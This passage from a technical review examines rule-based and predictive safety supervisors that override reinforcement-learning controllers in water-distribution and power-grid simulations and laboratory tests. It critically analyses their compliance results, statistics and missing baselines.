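Group 2's tank is already too low, so correction applies. Group 3's tank is still within its band, but linear extrapolation puts its level at 0.31 + 2 × (0.31 − 0.37) = 0.19 in two hours, so the agent starts the pumps early. In zone 4 the level is far from its limits, but high demand triggers the demand tier. The agent sends 11110, which is action 30, and EPANET simulates the next hour with four pump groups running instead of one.

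Two of the three changes protect a tank. The third pumps water into a tank that is already more than half full, at the hour when electricity is most expensive. Islam and colleagues do not list electricity prices among the agent's beliefs, and without them the agent cannot postpone such pumping to a cheaper hour.

A straight-line forecast is also crude. It works while demand changes slowly but fails at turning points, such as when demand starts to rise in the morning. If a tank's level holds steady at 0.30 from four to five in the morning, the forecast for seven is also 0.30, regardless of how much water people use in between.

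### The simulated week

Islam and colleagues simulated 168 hours with the controller alone and 168 hours with the supervisor added. They left out Tank 2, because no pump command affects it. The compliance rates for the other tanks were as follows.

| | Tank 1 | Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Tank 5 | Tank 6 | Tank 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 84% | 64% | 61% | 80% | 98% | 69% | 76% |
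| With supervisor | 97% | 94% | 62% | 92% | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| Change in points | +13 | +30 | +1 | +12 | −15 | +12 | +9 |

Violations fell 37%, from about 242 tank-hours to about 153, where one tank-hour is one tank outside its band for one hour. More than half of the net gain came from Tank 3. Without that tank, the average would have risen from 78% to 83%.

Even the supervised system was outside its limits about 15% of the time, and only Tank 1 stayed within them more than 95% of the time. These violations occurred even though the supervisor checks every command and puts tank levels above everything else. Some may have occurred while a tank was recovering, since a correction can take several hours to bring a level back. Others come from the rules and the plant, as in Tanks 6 and 4.

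The severity figures need some care. Mean severity fell from 0.0814 to 0.0553, or by 32%. This average includes all the hours without a violation, which count as zero. Dividing by the share of hours in violation gives the average severity of a violation:

- controller alone: 0.0814 / 0.2402 = 0.34
- with supervisor: 0.0553 / 0.1520 = 0.36

The supervisor made violations rarer, but those that remained were no milder.

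Both averages are also impossible under Islam and colleagues' definition of severity as the distance beyond the safe band. That distance cannot exceed 0.2 in a tank whose level runs from 0 to 1, or 0.1 with their hard bounds. They may have divided it by 0.2, as they did for the penalty in training. If so, the average violation was about 0.07 beyond the safe band, roughly 70% of the way from the safety limit to the hard bound, where EPANET cuts the tank off. Many of the remaining violations would then have been substantial.

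### Two tanks on one pump group

Tank 6 shares a pump group with Tank 7, and the supervisor's rules for that group use only Tank 7's level. Islam and colleagues attribute the fall in Tank 6's compliance to this.

Such a fall can happen when the agent repairs one violation and causes another. Suppose Tank 7 is at 0.18, Tank 6 is at 0.78, and the controller proposes "off". The correction tier starts the pumps because Tank 7 is too low. An hour later, Tank 7 has recovered to 0.24, but Tank 6 has risen to 0.84, a violation that no rule in the agent's program can detect.

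The learned controller did not have this blind spot, because its inputs include every tank and its training penalised violations in all of them. It kept Tank 6 within limits 98% of the time and Tank 7 only 69% of the time, which may have been the best compromise it had found for the pair. The supervisor shifted this compromise towards Tank 7, which gained about 20 hours within its band over the week, while Tank 6 lost about 25. The supervisor therefore increased total violations for this pump group.

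Adding Tank 6 to the rules would help in some hours. For example, a rule could forbid starting the pumps when Tank 6 is nearly full and Tank 7 is still within its band. But when one tank is too low and the other too high, a single on/off command cannot correct both. The programmer then has to decide which tank matters more, or give the agent control of a valve between them.

### A tank that reacts too late

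Tank 4, where the level changes rapidly and responds with a lag, improved only from 61% to 62%. The correction tier will always be late in such a tank because it acts only after a violation, and its command then takes time to work. Anticipation should help if the look-ahead is longer than the lag and the forecast is accurate.

In some tanks, no rule of this kind is enough. One example is a smaller version of the tank from the start of the report, with the same one-hour delay, in which customers draw between 0.05 and 0.20 an hour and the pump adds 0.35. When the pump is idle and the level is 0.58, near the middle of the band, either command can lead to a violation. If the agent orders "off" and demand is high, the level falls by 0.20 in each of the next two hours and reaches 0.18. If it orders "on" and demand is low, the level falls to 0.53 in the first hour and then rises by 0.30 to 0.83.

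An accurate demand forecast would settle the choice. Shorter time steps might also settle it if the delay shortened with them, because the agent could then stop the pump after twenty minutes. The competition rules used 15-minute hydraulic steps, whereas Islam and colleagues use one-hour steps. They do not report Tank 4's flow rates or the length of its lag, so it is unclear how much of the 38% a better supervisor could have prevented.

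### What the extra compliance cost

The average normalised cost rose from 0.168 to 0.218, which is 30% more. Islam and colleagues call the increase modest and statistically significant. It does not follow that the electricity bill rose by 30%. To obtain the cost score for training, they passed the bill through an inverse-logit function, which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

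If the test used the same score, an hour at 0.218 instead of 0.168 raises z by about 0.32. How much money that represents depends on how the bill was scaled beforehand, which the paper does not report.

The cost comparison also depends on how much water is left in the tanks at the end of the week. A controller can lower its bill by letting the tanks run down, which defers the cost of refilling them to the following week. The competition rules prevented this by requiring every tank to end with at least as much water as it started with. Islam and colleagues do not report the final tank levels. If the tanks ended the week fuller under supervision, part of the extra cost paid for stored water rather than safety.

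The demand tier probably added to the cost too, but the amount is unknown because Islam and colleagues do not report how often the agent overrode the controller or which tier was responsible. Readers could use a log of overrides by tier to check whether the extra spending went toward preventing violations.

Frequent overrides could also increase pump starts, which wear out the equipment. Islam and colleagues intend to include switching in future rules. Results from another learned controller suggest that this would reduce compliance. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, allowing at most 12 control changes a day instead of 96 raised the number of violations over 40 test cases from 239 to 471.

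### How far one week goes

Islam and colleagues checked their safety results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between the two systems for each tank and hour, ranks the differences by size, and measures how far the ranks favour one system. The p-values were 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ for severity and 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the occurrence of violations. A third measure, the distance from the middle level of 0.5, fell from 0.191 to 0.168 (p = 0.00027).

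These p-values treat the 6 × 168 = 1,008 pairs as independent, which they are not. A tank that is too low at two o'clock will often still be too low at three, and tanks in the same network affect one another. For a series in which correlation fades steadily with time, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent observations is

n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between one hour and the next. With a ρ of 0.9, the 168 hours of one tank are worth about 9 independent ones. The improvement may well be real, since four of the six tanks gained at least 12 points, but the p-values greatly exaggerate how certain it is.

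There was only one controller and one sequence of demand and prices, so sampling more hours from the same week would not solve the problem. Hajgató and colleagues trained their controller four times on each network and set aside 50 demand scenarios for testing. Islam and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and want to test longer periods and more varied conditions.

The most important missing comparison is with the rules alone. Water utilities ran pumps by simple rules long before reinforcement learning, and EPANET has such rules built in. US EPA's *Water network controls*, a software documentation page, describes their "IF condition; THEN action" format, in which a tank level or the time of day can switch a pump. The D-Town file came with a set of pump controls. If those controls, or the Jason rules without the learned controller, achieved 85% compliance at the same cost, the learned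 controller would contribute nothing. If they achieved it at a much higher cost, the case for combining rules with a learned controller would be far stronger.

A second useful comparison would be with a controller retrained with more weight on safety, since penalties trade off against savings. It may or may not reach 85% at a lower cost than the supervisor did. Islam and colleagues have published their source code, so other researchers can run both comparisons.

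D-Town itself may also limit what any controller can achieve. Salomons and colleagues designed the problem so that the existing pumps, pipes and tanks could not meet the forecast demand, and competitors had to enlarge them. Islam and colleagues mention no upgrades. If they used the original network with the forecast demand, some of the violations were unavoidable.

Finally, the test did not cover one of the main reasons for having a supervisor. Islam and colleagues argue that written rules let the operator avoid retraining the scheduler when limits change with the seasons, but they kept the limits fixed throughout the week.

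### Anticipation by simulation

For the anticipation tier, Islam and colleagues cite a more ambitious method. Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, let an agent simulate its own future. The method needs two models. One is a function e(s, a), which gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The other is the agent's own program, written as a function π(s) that lists the possible actions in order of preference. To find the state t steps ahead, the agent repeatedly applies its first preference, π(s)[1]:

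f(s, 0) = s
f(s, t) = f(e(s, π(s)[1]), t − 1)

Because the agent follows its own preferences, it has only one future to calculate, which takes six steps for a look-ahead of six hours. A planner that ignores those preferences has to consider every possible sequence of D-Town's 32 actions over the same period, and there are 32⁶ of them, or about a billion.

The programmer also defines what counts as a problem, such as a forbidden state or a missed deadline. If the simulated future contains one, the agent tries lower-ranked actions until it reaches a state from which its usual preferences lead to the goal without a problem. Hübner and colleagues tested this in grids where a wall blocked the route to the destination. Agents that always took their first preference got stuck, while agents that searched for alternatives found a way round. Some versions of the search changed course early, while others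 followed the original program until just before the obstacle.

Islam and colleagues did not try this method, but it would suit the pump controller well because the Q-values already rank all 32 actions. The supervisor could simulate the top-ranked action in EPANET, check the resulting levels of all the tanks, and move to the next action if any tank left its band. This check would detect the harm to Tank 6 without a special rule. The supervisor would fall back on the highest-ranked action that passed, whereas a written rule only turns a pump on or off.

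The result would depend on the model. Hübner and colleagues begin with a perfect model of a world that only the agent's actions can change, then turn to changing and uncertain worlds. They acknowledge that a good model may be hard to obtain. EPANET supplies the hydraulics for a water network, but somebody still has to forecast demand. If the forecast is poor, a supervisor that waits until the last moment to intervene will sometimes be too late.

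### The driving agent that came before

The pump supervisor has a close predecessor in simulated driving, and the two papers share an author, Rafael Cardoso. Al Shukairi and Cardoso (2023), in *ML-MAS*, combined a Jason agent with ready-trained driving models in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. A component called the orchestrator sits between them. In each frame, a twentieth of a second, it works as follows:

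1. If the agent has ordered an action for several frames, such as braking, the orchestrator repeats it and consults neither the driving model nor the agent.
2. Otherwise it obtains the driving model's proposal and reduces the sensor data to a few facts. From more than 50,000 laser measurements, it keeps the two nearest points in each of six directions.
3. If these facts match no trigger in the agent's plans, it carries out the model's proposal.
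4. If they do match, it asks the agent. A command from the agent takes priority over the proposal, and if the agent has none, the proposal stands.

Islam and colleagues present their design as safer because it places control in the BDI agent. The agent's command also prevails in ML-MAS, so the designs differ less than this suggests. In the pump design, every proposal goes through the agent, while in ML-MAS the orchestrator decides which frames the agent receives. A fault in the orchestrator's filter could therefore stop frames that show a dangerous situation from reaching the agent. A pump network with one decision an hour doesn't need such a filter. Engineers also have less to verify when a single program is in charge. No experiment has compared the two arrangements on the same task.

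Al Shukairi and Cardoso wrote seven plans after watching where driving models failed. One plan brakes for an obstacle that is close in front and less than two metres to the side. It brakes for three frames per unit of speed, so a speed reading of 10 means 30 frames, or one and a half seconds. Two other plans are mainly for making progress rather than avoiding collisions. One prompts the car to move when the light turns green, and the other manoeuvres it out of a traffic jam.

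With a driving model called LAV, the agent cut collisions from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre while controlling the car in 8.1% of frames. Al Shukairi and Cardoso also recorded how often each plan acted, which the pump study did not. The traffic-jam plan acted in only 0.3% of frames but improved the driving score the most, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how much each rule contributes.

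The results were weaker with a second model, TransFuser. The overall driving score rose from 44.8% to 48.4% because the car completed more of its routes, but the score for avoiding infractions, where higher is better, fell from 51.0% to 48.9%. Al Shukairi and Cardoso note that they wrote most of the plans after watching LAV. A supervisor can be connected to any controller, but rules written around one controller's mistakes may not suit another's. The pump rules should transfer better because they are based on the tanks' limits, but Islam and colleagues tested them with only one controller.

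### Learning inside the agent

Supervision is an unusual way to combine BDI agents with reinforcement learning. Parmiggiani and colleagues found fewer than 20 papers that integrate the two, going back to the early 2000s. Several of the recent systems they compare put the learning inside the agent, as plans or actions in Jason. The examples were mostly small, such as moving through a grid of 12 to 30 squares. Parmiggiani and colleagues regard their system as the first of these to address safety, through the teacher agent that overrides a learner's experience during training.

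They also put the two kinds of agent on the same team in a version of the video game *Among Us*, where four impostors have to eliminate the crew without being caught. Four learning agents won only 17.5% of their games, because each avoided killing in front of witnesses and so acted too slowly for the team. Two learners with two BDI agents won 44.4%, and four BDI agents won 52%. The best result, 55%, came from three BDI agents and one learner.

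The last team's small lead over the all-BDI team is weak evidence that mixing helps, and no agent in the game could veto another's move. However, Parmiggiani and colleagues also ran the symbolic agents on their own, a comparison that is missing for D-Town. Those agents did far better than the learners and almost as well as the best mixture.

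## A predictive supervisor on a laboratory water network

In the Aalborg University doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, Ledesma (2022) placed a "policy supervisor" over a controller that was still learning and tested both on real pumps, pipes and a raised tank. The supervisor predicts the tank level one time step ahead and overrides the controller if the prediction is outside the safety limits. Islam and colleagues had instead supervised an already trained policy in a simulator.

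### A town at laboratory scale

The test network imitates Bjerringbro, a small Danish town whose utility switches its pumps on and off by tank level. Better control usually requires a detailed model of the network. Ledesma, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2020) point out in *Optimal Control for Water Distribution Networks with Unknown Dynamics* that such models are often unavailable or too expensive for small utilities. A controller that learns on site from measurements could avoid that expense.

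In the laboratory, motorised valves reproduce the town's daily pattern of consumption, and air pressure in closed tanks simulates differences in height. The maximum supply flow is about 0.4 cubic metres an hour, compared with the town's 80, and several days of operation can be simulated in hours. The first tests used one pressure zone. Later tests added a second, higher zone, whose booster pump draws water from the raised tank. The control program received the flow at each pumping station and the tank level, and set the flow of the main pump once a minute.

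### Learning on the job

The controller uses Q-learning without a neural network. Its Q-function is a quadratic polynomial in the tank level, the pump flow and a few sine and cosine waves that follow the daily cycle of demand. With two frequencies in the daily pattern, the polynomial has 28 coefficients. Each Q-value is an expected penalty, so the best action has the lowest value. The penalty increases with distance from a target level and with high pump flows. Because the polynomial is quadratic, a short formula gives the best flow, and engineers can read this formula much more easily than a network's weights.

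The learning program starts from an arbitrary policy and corrects the coefficients after each batch of measurements. In an earlier simulation without a supervisor, the tank fell to its minimum level, and the controller took about 15 days to find a better policy. A utility could not accept this, so the supervisor has to make exploration safe.

Ledesma's controller, unlike Islam and colleagues', learns from the flow the pump actually delivered, even when a fallback action set it, so overrides give it data from states near the limits. But if the supervisor keeps ordering the same flow, the data vary too little for the program to estimate the coefficients, so Ledesma adds a small random signal to the fallback action too. This signal can push the level over a limit, a risk Ledesma accepts so that the controller can keep learning.

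*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that learning behind a perfect safety filter is safe and keeps the usual convergence guarantees, provided that every training run starts in a safe state. A perfect filter restricts the controller no more than safety requires. Ledesma's supervisor does not meet this standard because it relies on an approximate model.

### One step ahead

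Ledesma calls this approximation the nominal model. It makes the next level a linear function of the current level, the pump flow and the average demand. For a straight-sided tank, this is a simple water balance:

x̂(t+1) = x(t) + (Δt/A) · (u(t) − d_av)

Here x̂ is the predicted level, x the measured level, u the pump flow, Δt the time step, A the tank's cross-sectional area and d_av the average demand.

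At each step, the supervisor puts the controller's proposed flow into this equation. If the predicted level is within the limits, the pump receives the proposed flow. Otherwise, the supervisor considers only flows that the pump can deliver and that keep the predicted level within the limits. The first version, in the conference paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (2021), chooses the one with the lowest Q-value. Early in learning, the Q-values are poor, so the choice may be wasteful, but it still satisfies the limits in the model. The later version mainly looks for the permitted flow closest to the proposal, which interferes less with learning.

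Suppose the example tank has a variable-speed pump that responds at once and can add anything from 0 to 0.12 an hour. Average demand is 0.07, the level is 0.22 and the controller proposes a flow of 0.03. The predicted level is 0.22 + 0.03 − 0.07 = 0.18, which is below the limit of 0.20, so the supervisor overrides the controller. The closest permitted flow is 0.05, which gives a predicted level of exactly 0.20. But if demand in that hour is 0.10, the level falls to 0.17. When a fallback action brings the predicted level only to the limit, the actual level will fall below it whenever demand is above average.

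One step of look-ahead is enough only if every state within the limits is recoverable. Ledesma assumes this, on the grounds that the pump is strong enough to correct a bad trajectory in a single step.

### Learning the model's error

A badly calibrated model can miss breaches and cause needless overrides. In one laboratory test, Ledesma deliberately set the model's tank area to 0.4 times the true value and its average demand to half the true value. With the same errors, the prediction for the example tank would be x + 2.5 · (u − 0.035). At a level of 0.22 and a flow of 0.04, the model predicts 0.2325, but average demand would take the level to 0.19. The supervisor would accept the proposal and the tank would leave its band. At a level of 0.78 and a flow of 0.07, average demand would leave the level unchanged, but the model predicts 0.8675, so the supervisor would intervene unnecessarily.

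The later version learns to correct such errors. After each step it computes the residual, which is the measured level minus the nominal prediction. In the first case above, the residual is 0.19 − 0.2325 = −0.0425. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity from measurements made under similar conditions, then predicts the next residual. It gives both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. With a single stored residual y and no measurement noise, these are

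μ = y · e^(−s²/2)

σ = σ_f · √(1 − e^(−s²))

where s measures how far the new conditions are from the stored ones, and σ_f is the uncertainty before any data arrive. Under identical conditions (s = 0), μ is −0.0425 and σ is 0. The corrected prediction is then 0.19, so the supervisor detects the breach. At s = 1, μ shrinks to about −0.026 and σ is already 80% of σ_f. Under very different conditions, μ is close to zero and the supervisor is back to the nominal prediction, but the large σ shows that this prediction is unreliable.

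The conditions include the daily waves as well as the level and pump flow, so the Gaussian process can learn that demand is above average every morning. No amount of calibration would let the nominal model represent this pattern.

The supervisor adds μ to the nominal prediction and moves each limit inwards by K · σ. Ledesma set K to 1 in the laboratory. If the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is correct, the actual value has about a 16% chance of falling below the original lower limit when the prediction is exactly on the tightened one. A larger K would make breaches rarer but leave the controller less room to explore.

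When σ is very large, the tightened limits can cross and leave no permitted level. Ledesma's supervisor then sets K to 0, which removes the margin when the prediction is least certain. It also permits violations at a penalty, so that the calculation always has a solution. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) examines a related difficulty in combining machine-learned advice with a trusted controller. If the program computes the set of safe actions naively at each step, the set can be empty. The policy therefore has to be conservative enough beforehand that a safe action will still exist.

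### Four tests

Ledesma reports one simulation and three laboratory tests of the supervised controller.

| Test | Length | Nominal model | Period of frequent overrides | Tank level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one zone | 30 days | rough | days 7 to 16 | hovered near the lower limit, then reached the target |
| Laboratory, one zone | 60 days on the plot's time scale | rough | early part of the test | eventually crossed the safety limits |
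| Laboratory, two zones | 12 hours | calibrated to the laboratory | first 5 hours | hovered near the limits, then slowly settled |
| Laboratory, two zones, with Gaussian process | 15 hours | area × 0.4, demand × 0.5 | first 6 hours or so | within limits after hour 6 |

In the simulation, the initial policy did not compensate for demand, and the tank slowly emptied. From day 7, the supervisor repeatedly pushed the level back from the limit while the controller kept learning. By day 16, the controller could hold the target level with smooth changes in flow.

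The first laboratory test shows the risk of using a rough model. According to the 2021 paper, the supervisor needs only the direction of the pump's effect and a broad estimate of average demand. With such a model, the supervisor was rather cautious in simulation but less so in the laboratory, where the water level eventually broke the limits. The paper attributes this to the model's inaccuracy. Another paper in the thesis, which describes the laboratory, reports no violations in the same test. The first account is more credible because it describes the test in more detail and reports a failure of its own method.

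For the 12-hour test, Ledesma calibrated the nominal model to the laboratory. The supervisor dominated for the first five hours, or about 300 decisions at one per minute, before the controller's own policy took over.

In the 15-hour test, the Gaussian process started from random data. In the first two hours, its predictions were so uncertain that the supervisor intervened even when the water level was far from its limits. By about the fourth hour, the predictions had improved enough for the tank to operate close to the limits. After hour 6, the level moved towards its target and stayed within the limits, and the supervisor intervened only to keep the stored water fresh.

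The Gaussian process made a badly calibrated model usable, with a learning period only slightly longer than in the calibrated test. It also predicted more accurately than the nominal model. Ledesma did not run the badly calibrated model without the Gaussian process, so it is unclear how much safety the process added. Ledesma plots the overrides but gives no count of them and no compliance rates, so these results cannot be compared directly with those from D-Town.

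### Keeping the water fresh

Water that stays in a tank too long loses quality, so the 2022 supervisor has a second limit, a minimum daily turnover. Ledesma estimates turnover from the level alone:

turnover = 100 · (sum of the day's rises in level) / (average level)

If the rises add up to 0.09 metres and the average level is 0.30 metres, the turnover is 30% a day. Ledesma cites a recommendation to replace all the water every three to five days, or 20–33% a day.

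The controller's quadratic cost function cannot express the turnover goal, so the supervisor enforces it. This creates a conflict, because the controller is rewarded for holding the level steady, while turnover requires the level to fall and rise. Overrides therefore continued after the controller had learned its policy. In the 12-hour test, Ledesma relaxed the turnover limit to give priority to the level limits. The thesis warns that badly balanced goals could lead the supervisor to overrule the controller constantly.

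### Prediction instead of thresholds

The predictive supervisor judges each proposal separately, whereas a threshold rule such as "start the pump below 0.40" has to allow for the worst proposal the controller might make. In the example above, the supervisor refuses a flow of 0.03 at a level of 0.22 but would accept 0.06. A rule that extends the recent trend, as in the illustration of the BDI agent's anticipation tier, gives the same forecast whatever the controller proposes. The supervisor can also order just enough water to stay within the limits, while the BDI agent's rule tiers switch whole pump groups on or off.

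However, someone has to supply the tank's area and the average demand, and update them when the network or its customers change. The Gaussian process automates some of this work, but it needs several hours of varied data, and until then its margins may be too wide or missing.

Whether this approach costs less than a detailed model depends on the utility. After interviewing two experts, Ledesma concluded that a long learning period would be acceptable if the water supply stayed safe, and that small utilities mainly lack the staff to maintain advanced controllers. Ledesma also concedes that some model-free controllers need so much configuration in advance that they cost as much as model-based ones.

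### Work since 2022

Research since these tests has mostly developed the components further, without moving a supervised learning controller onto a utility's network. *Economic Predictive Control with Periodic Horizon for Water Distribution Networks* (2023) used a linear tank model for Randers, a Danish city whose network has 4,549 nodes and eight pumping stations. The model's coefficients came from a least-squares fit to EPANET simulations, which is more systematic than Ledesma's rough estimates. Two of the city's three tanks have almost the same level because a large pipe joins them, so the model needs only two levels. The method plans the pumping directly from this model, with no learning controller to supervise. It requires an EPANET model of the network, which a small utility may not have.

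Researchers at Aalborg University have continued to work on water networks with several controllers and on safe learning. The university's web page *Smart Water Infrastructures Laboratory* lists a 2023 paper on decentralised control of a water network and a 2024 paper by Misra and Wisniewski on "p-safe" reinforcement learning.

A more recent method does not need an accurate plant model. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the supervisor itself by reinforcement learning. Like Ledesma's, their supervisor finds a replacement action by solving a small optimisation problem, but it learns the problem's coefficients directly. Because the problem keeps a fixed mathematical form, they can certify that the trained supervisor stays safe over time, which is harder to do for an ordinary neural network. In numerical tests, it kept within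 the limits better than conventional model-based filters and intervened less.

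## Simulation-based vetoes in power grid control

Ledesma's supervisor could predict a tank level from a simple water balance, but a power grid supervisor has to simulate the whole network to check a switching action, because one action changes the flow on many lines at once. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, placed such a supervisor over a learned grid controller. After a forced line outage, the supervised controller kept a simulated grid running about three times as long as the controller alone, but power lines still exceeded their limits.

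### Line loading and cascades

Current heats a power line and makes it sag. Grid2Op's *Power Grid 101 notebook* explains that an overheated line can break, or touch a tree and set it on fire. Each line therefore has a thermal limit on its current. A line's loading, written ρ, is its current divided by this limit, so a line at 85% of its limit has a loading of 0.85.

If a line stays above its limit for too long, automatic protection disconnects it. Customers still draw the same power, so the remaining lines have to carry more. Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts, supply a town that needs 240 megawatts. Each carries 80, a loading of 0.8. If lightning knocks out one line, the other two carry 120 each, a loading of 1.2. Unless somebody acts, protection soon disconnects them too, and the town loses its supply. Engineers call such a chain of disconnections a cascade.

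In larger networks, the flow redistributes unevenly. In the notebook's eight-line example, removing a line that was at 73% of its limit raised the loading of three others by 12 to 18 percentage points, bringing one of them to its limit, and lowered the loading of the remaining four. Regrouping the connections inside a substation to split it into two electrical nodes then relieved the line at its limit without overloading another.

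Regrouping costs far less than paying power stations to change their output. But a large grid has tens of thousands of possible switching actions whose effects are hard to predict, so grid operators have become interested in reinforcement learning.

### Trying an action before taking it

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. The RL2Grid benchmark of Marchesini and colleagues is also built on it. At each step, which usually represents five minutes, the simulator applies the controller's action and computes the flow on every line from the new production and demand.

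The *Parameters* page of Grid2Op's documentation gives the simulator's default protection rules. A line disconnects after two steps above its thermal limit, or immediately if its current passes a second, higher threshold. It then stays out of service for ten steps. The run ends if a generator or a customer loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the flow equations have no solution.

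A controller can also test an action before taking it by calling "simulate", a function that applies the action to a forecast of production and demand and returns the predicted loading of every line. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes stricter tests, in which a program looks several steps ahead, repeats the simulation with demand raised by up to 10%, or disconnects more lines in the simulation to check whether the grid would survive their loss. According to the same page, these predictions are useless if the forecasts are poor.

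### Simulation checks in the L2RPN competitions

RTE and its partners used Grid2Op for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 edition, which had more than 300 participants. In the robustness track, controllers had to run a grid through 24 test weeks of 2,016 steps each while a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a program that never acted, and 80 meant completing the week.

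All of the top ten teams in each track simulated actions before taking one. Typically, a learned controller proposed a shortlist, and the simulation results determined which action to take. Checking actions by simulation was therefore common well before 2026, although Malik presents enforcing safety during operation as a departure from earlier L2RPN controllers. The main difference is that Malik's supervisor accepts or rejects a single proposal, while the competition programs compared several.

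Even with these checks, there were 9 weeks out of 24 in the robustness track that no controller completed. Almost all were in winter, when demand is high. According to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, a guide to the test grids, forecasts reached only one step ahead until the 2023 competition extended them to twelve. With a one-step forecast, a program can avoid an immediate overload but cannot tell whether the grid will still be manageable an hour later.

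The competition also compared learned controllers with rules alone, a comparison that is missing for D-Town. In a second track, which varied the share of renewable energy, a rule-based program that simulated 200 selected actions scored 49.32, while the winner, a learned controller from Baidu, scored 51.06. The gap was wider in the robustness track, where the corresponding scores were 41.38 and 59.26. The team from Huawei measured the benefit of learning more directly. Its rule-based program scored about 40 to 45, a network trained to imitate this program scored 40, and further training by reinforcement learning brought the network close to 50. Learning improved the results, but rules combined with simulation achieved most of the score without it.

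### Malik's veto

Malik trained a neural network with the PPO algorithm on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. At each step, the network proposes an action and the supervisor simulates it one step ahead. Writing ρ̂ for the predicted loading of a line, the supervisor rejects the proposal if

max ρ̂ > ρ_max

where the maximum runs over all lines. The main text of the paper sets the threshold ρ_max "typically" to 1.0. The appendix sets it to 0.98, which leaves a 2% margin for errors in the forecast.

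Malik calls a rejection a veto and the supervisor a shield, although the supervisor simulates each proposal as it arrives and has no precomputed set of permitted actions.

The paper gives two accounts of the fallback action. In the main text, the supervisor searches a small set of actions known to relieve overloads, such as disconnecting a line or cautiously changing a generator's output. It picks the action that passes the check and differs least from the proposal. In the appendix, the supervisor leaves the grid as it is. Only the main text's fallback can repair an overload, provided that the set contains a safe action.

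The available actions also differ. In the main text, they include reconnecting lines, changing generation and regrouping substations. In the appendix, the controller can only do nothing or disconnect one line. That would give it 21 choices on the training grid, none of which could restore a lost line.

Malik also tested a two-level controller whose upper level proposes goals for the network's layout. Malik does not explain how the lower level turns these goals into switching actions. In the appendix, the lower level is the supervisor, so it is unclear how this design differs from an ordinary controller with a supervisor.

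### The line-outage test

Malik forced a line outage in each of 20 runs on the training grid. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours of simulated time. The averages were as follows.

| | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Controller with supervisor | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with supervisor | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

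The ordinary controller copes badly with outages. When the supervisor rejected about 15% of its proposals, the grid lasted three times as long.

The results fall short of Malik's claim that safety is "a runtime invariant, independent of policy quality or training distribution". An invariant holds at every step, but an average peak of 1.14 means that lines exceeded their limits in at least some of the supervised runs, and an average of 158 steps means that some of these runs ended early. Safety also depended heavily on the policy, since the peak was 0.85 with the two-level controller and 1.14 with the ordinary one.

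A supervisor that only rejects actions cannot prevent every overload, because an outage can cause one before there is any proposal to check. The supervisor can also block the actions that would correct the overload. Suppose the town with three lines also has a small power station that can add 30 megawatts per step. After the outage, the two remaining lines are at a loading of 1.2, and the controller proposes to add 30 megawatts. Each line would then carry 105 megawatts, a loading of 1.05. This is still above the threshold, so the supervisor vetoes the proposal and takes no other action, leaving the loading at 1.2. At the next step it vetoes the same proposal again, and protection disconnects both lines. Without the supervisor, the loading would have fallen to 1.05 and then to 0.90, soon enough to keep both lines connected.

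The supervisor could avoid this mistake by also simulating the fallback action and allowing the proposal if its predicted overload is smaller than the fallback's. Malik does not describe such a comparison.

The two-level controller received only 0.25 vetoes per run, or about one every 800 steps, so its good result must come almost entirely from its own choices. Malik did not report how it performed without the supervisor in this test, or how long the grid would have lasted without any actions. The second figure matters because, with the action list in the appendix, a controller that mostly did nothing would also receive very few vetoes.

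Malik's tests without forced outages show another weakness of the one-step check. Over 30 runs, the supervisor raised the ordinary controller's survival from 164 to 188 steps. When it supervised random actions instead, the grid lasted only 102 steps, even though the average peak loading was 0.96. Each disconnection probably passed the loading check but left the grid weaker, until part of it lost its connection.

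### Transfer to a larger grid

Malik then ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. The paper describes this grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses (electrical nodes) in another. According to Grid2Op, it has 36 substations and 59 lines, and the word "large" in its name refers to the amount of data. L2RPN used the same network for the robustness track in 2020.

| | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
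|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Supervisor with a simple or random policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level controller alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-level controller with supervisor | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

All four versions lasted the full 200 steps with an average peak below the limit. The average peak was 0.88 for the ordinary controller without supervision and 0.87 for the full system. Malik's default was to average over only five runs, which makes a difference of 0.01 negligible, so the test provides little evidence that this grid needed a supervisor.

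The supervisor lowered the two-level controller's peak from 0.98 to 0.87. But without supervision, that controller loaded the lines more heavily than the ordinary one, so the supervisor mostly compensated for a disadvantage of the two-level design. The test lasted only 200 steps, a tenth of an L2RPN week, and a longer one might have shown differences between the four versions.

It is also unclear how the transfer worked. Malik's network has one output for each action, and the number of actions grows with the number of lines. Based on the appendix, it would need 21 outputs for the training grid and 60 for the larger one. The paper does not explain how a network trained with 21 outputs could run with 60. It also reports both 10.0 and 12.4 vetoes per run for what appears to be the same system on the same grid, and still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. Other researchers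 would need to reproduce these results before a grid operator could rely on them.

### Projection onto a safe set

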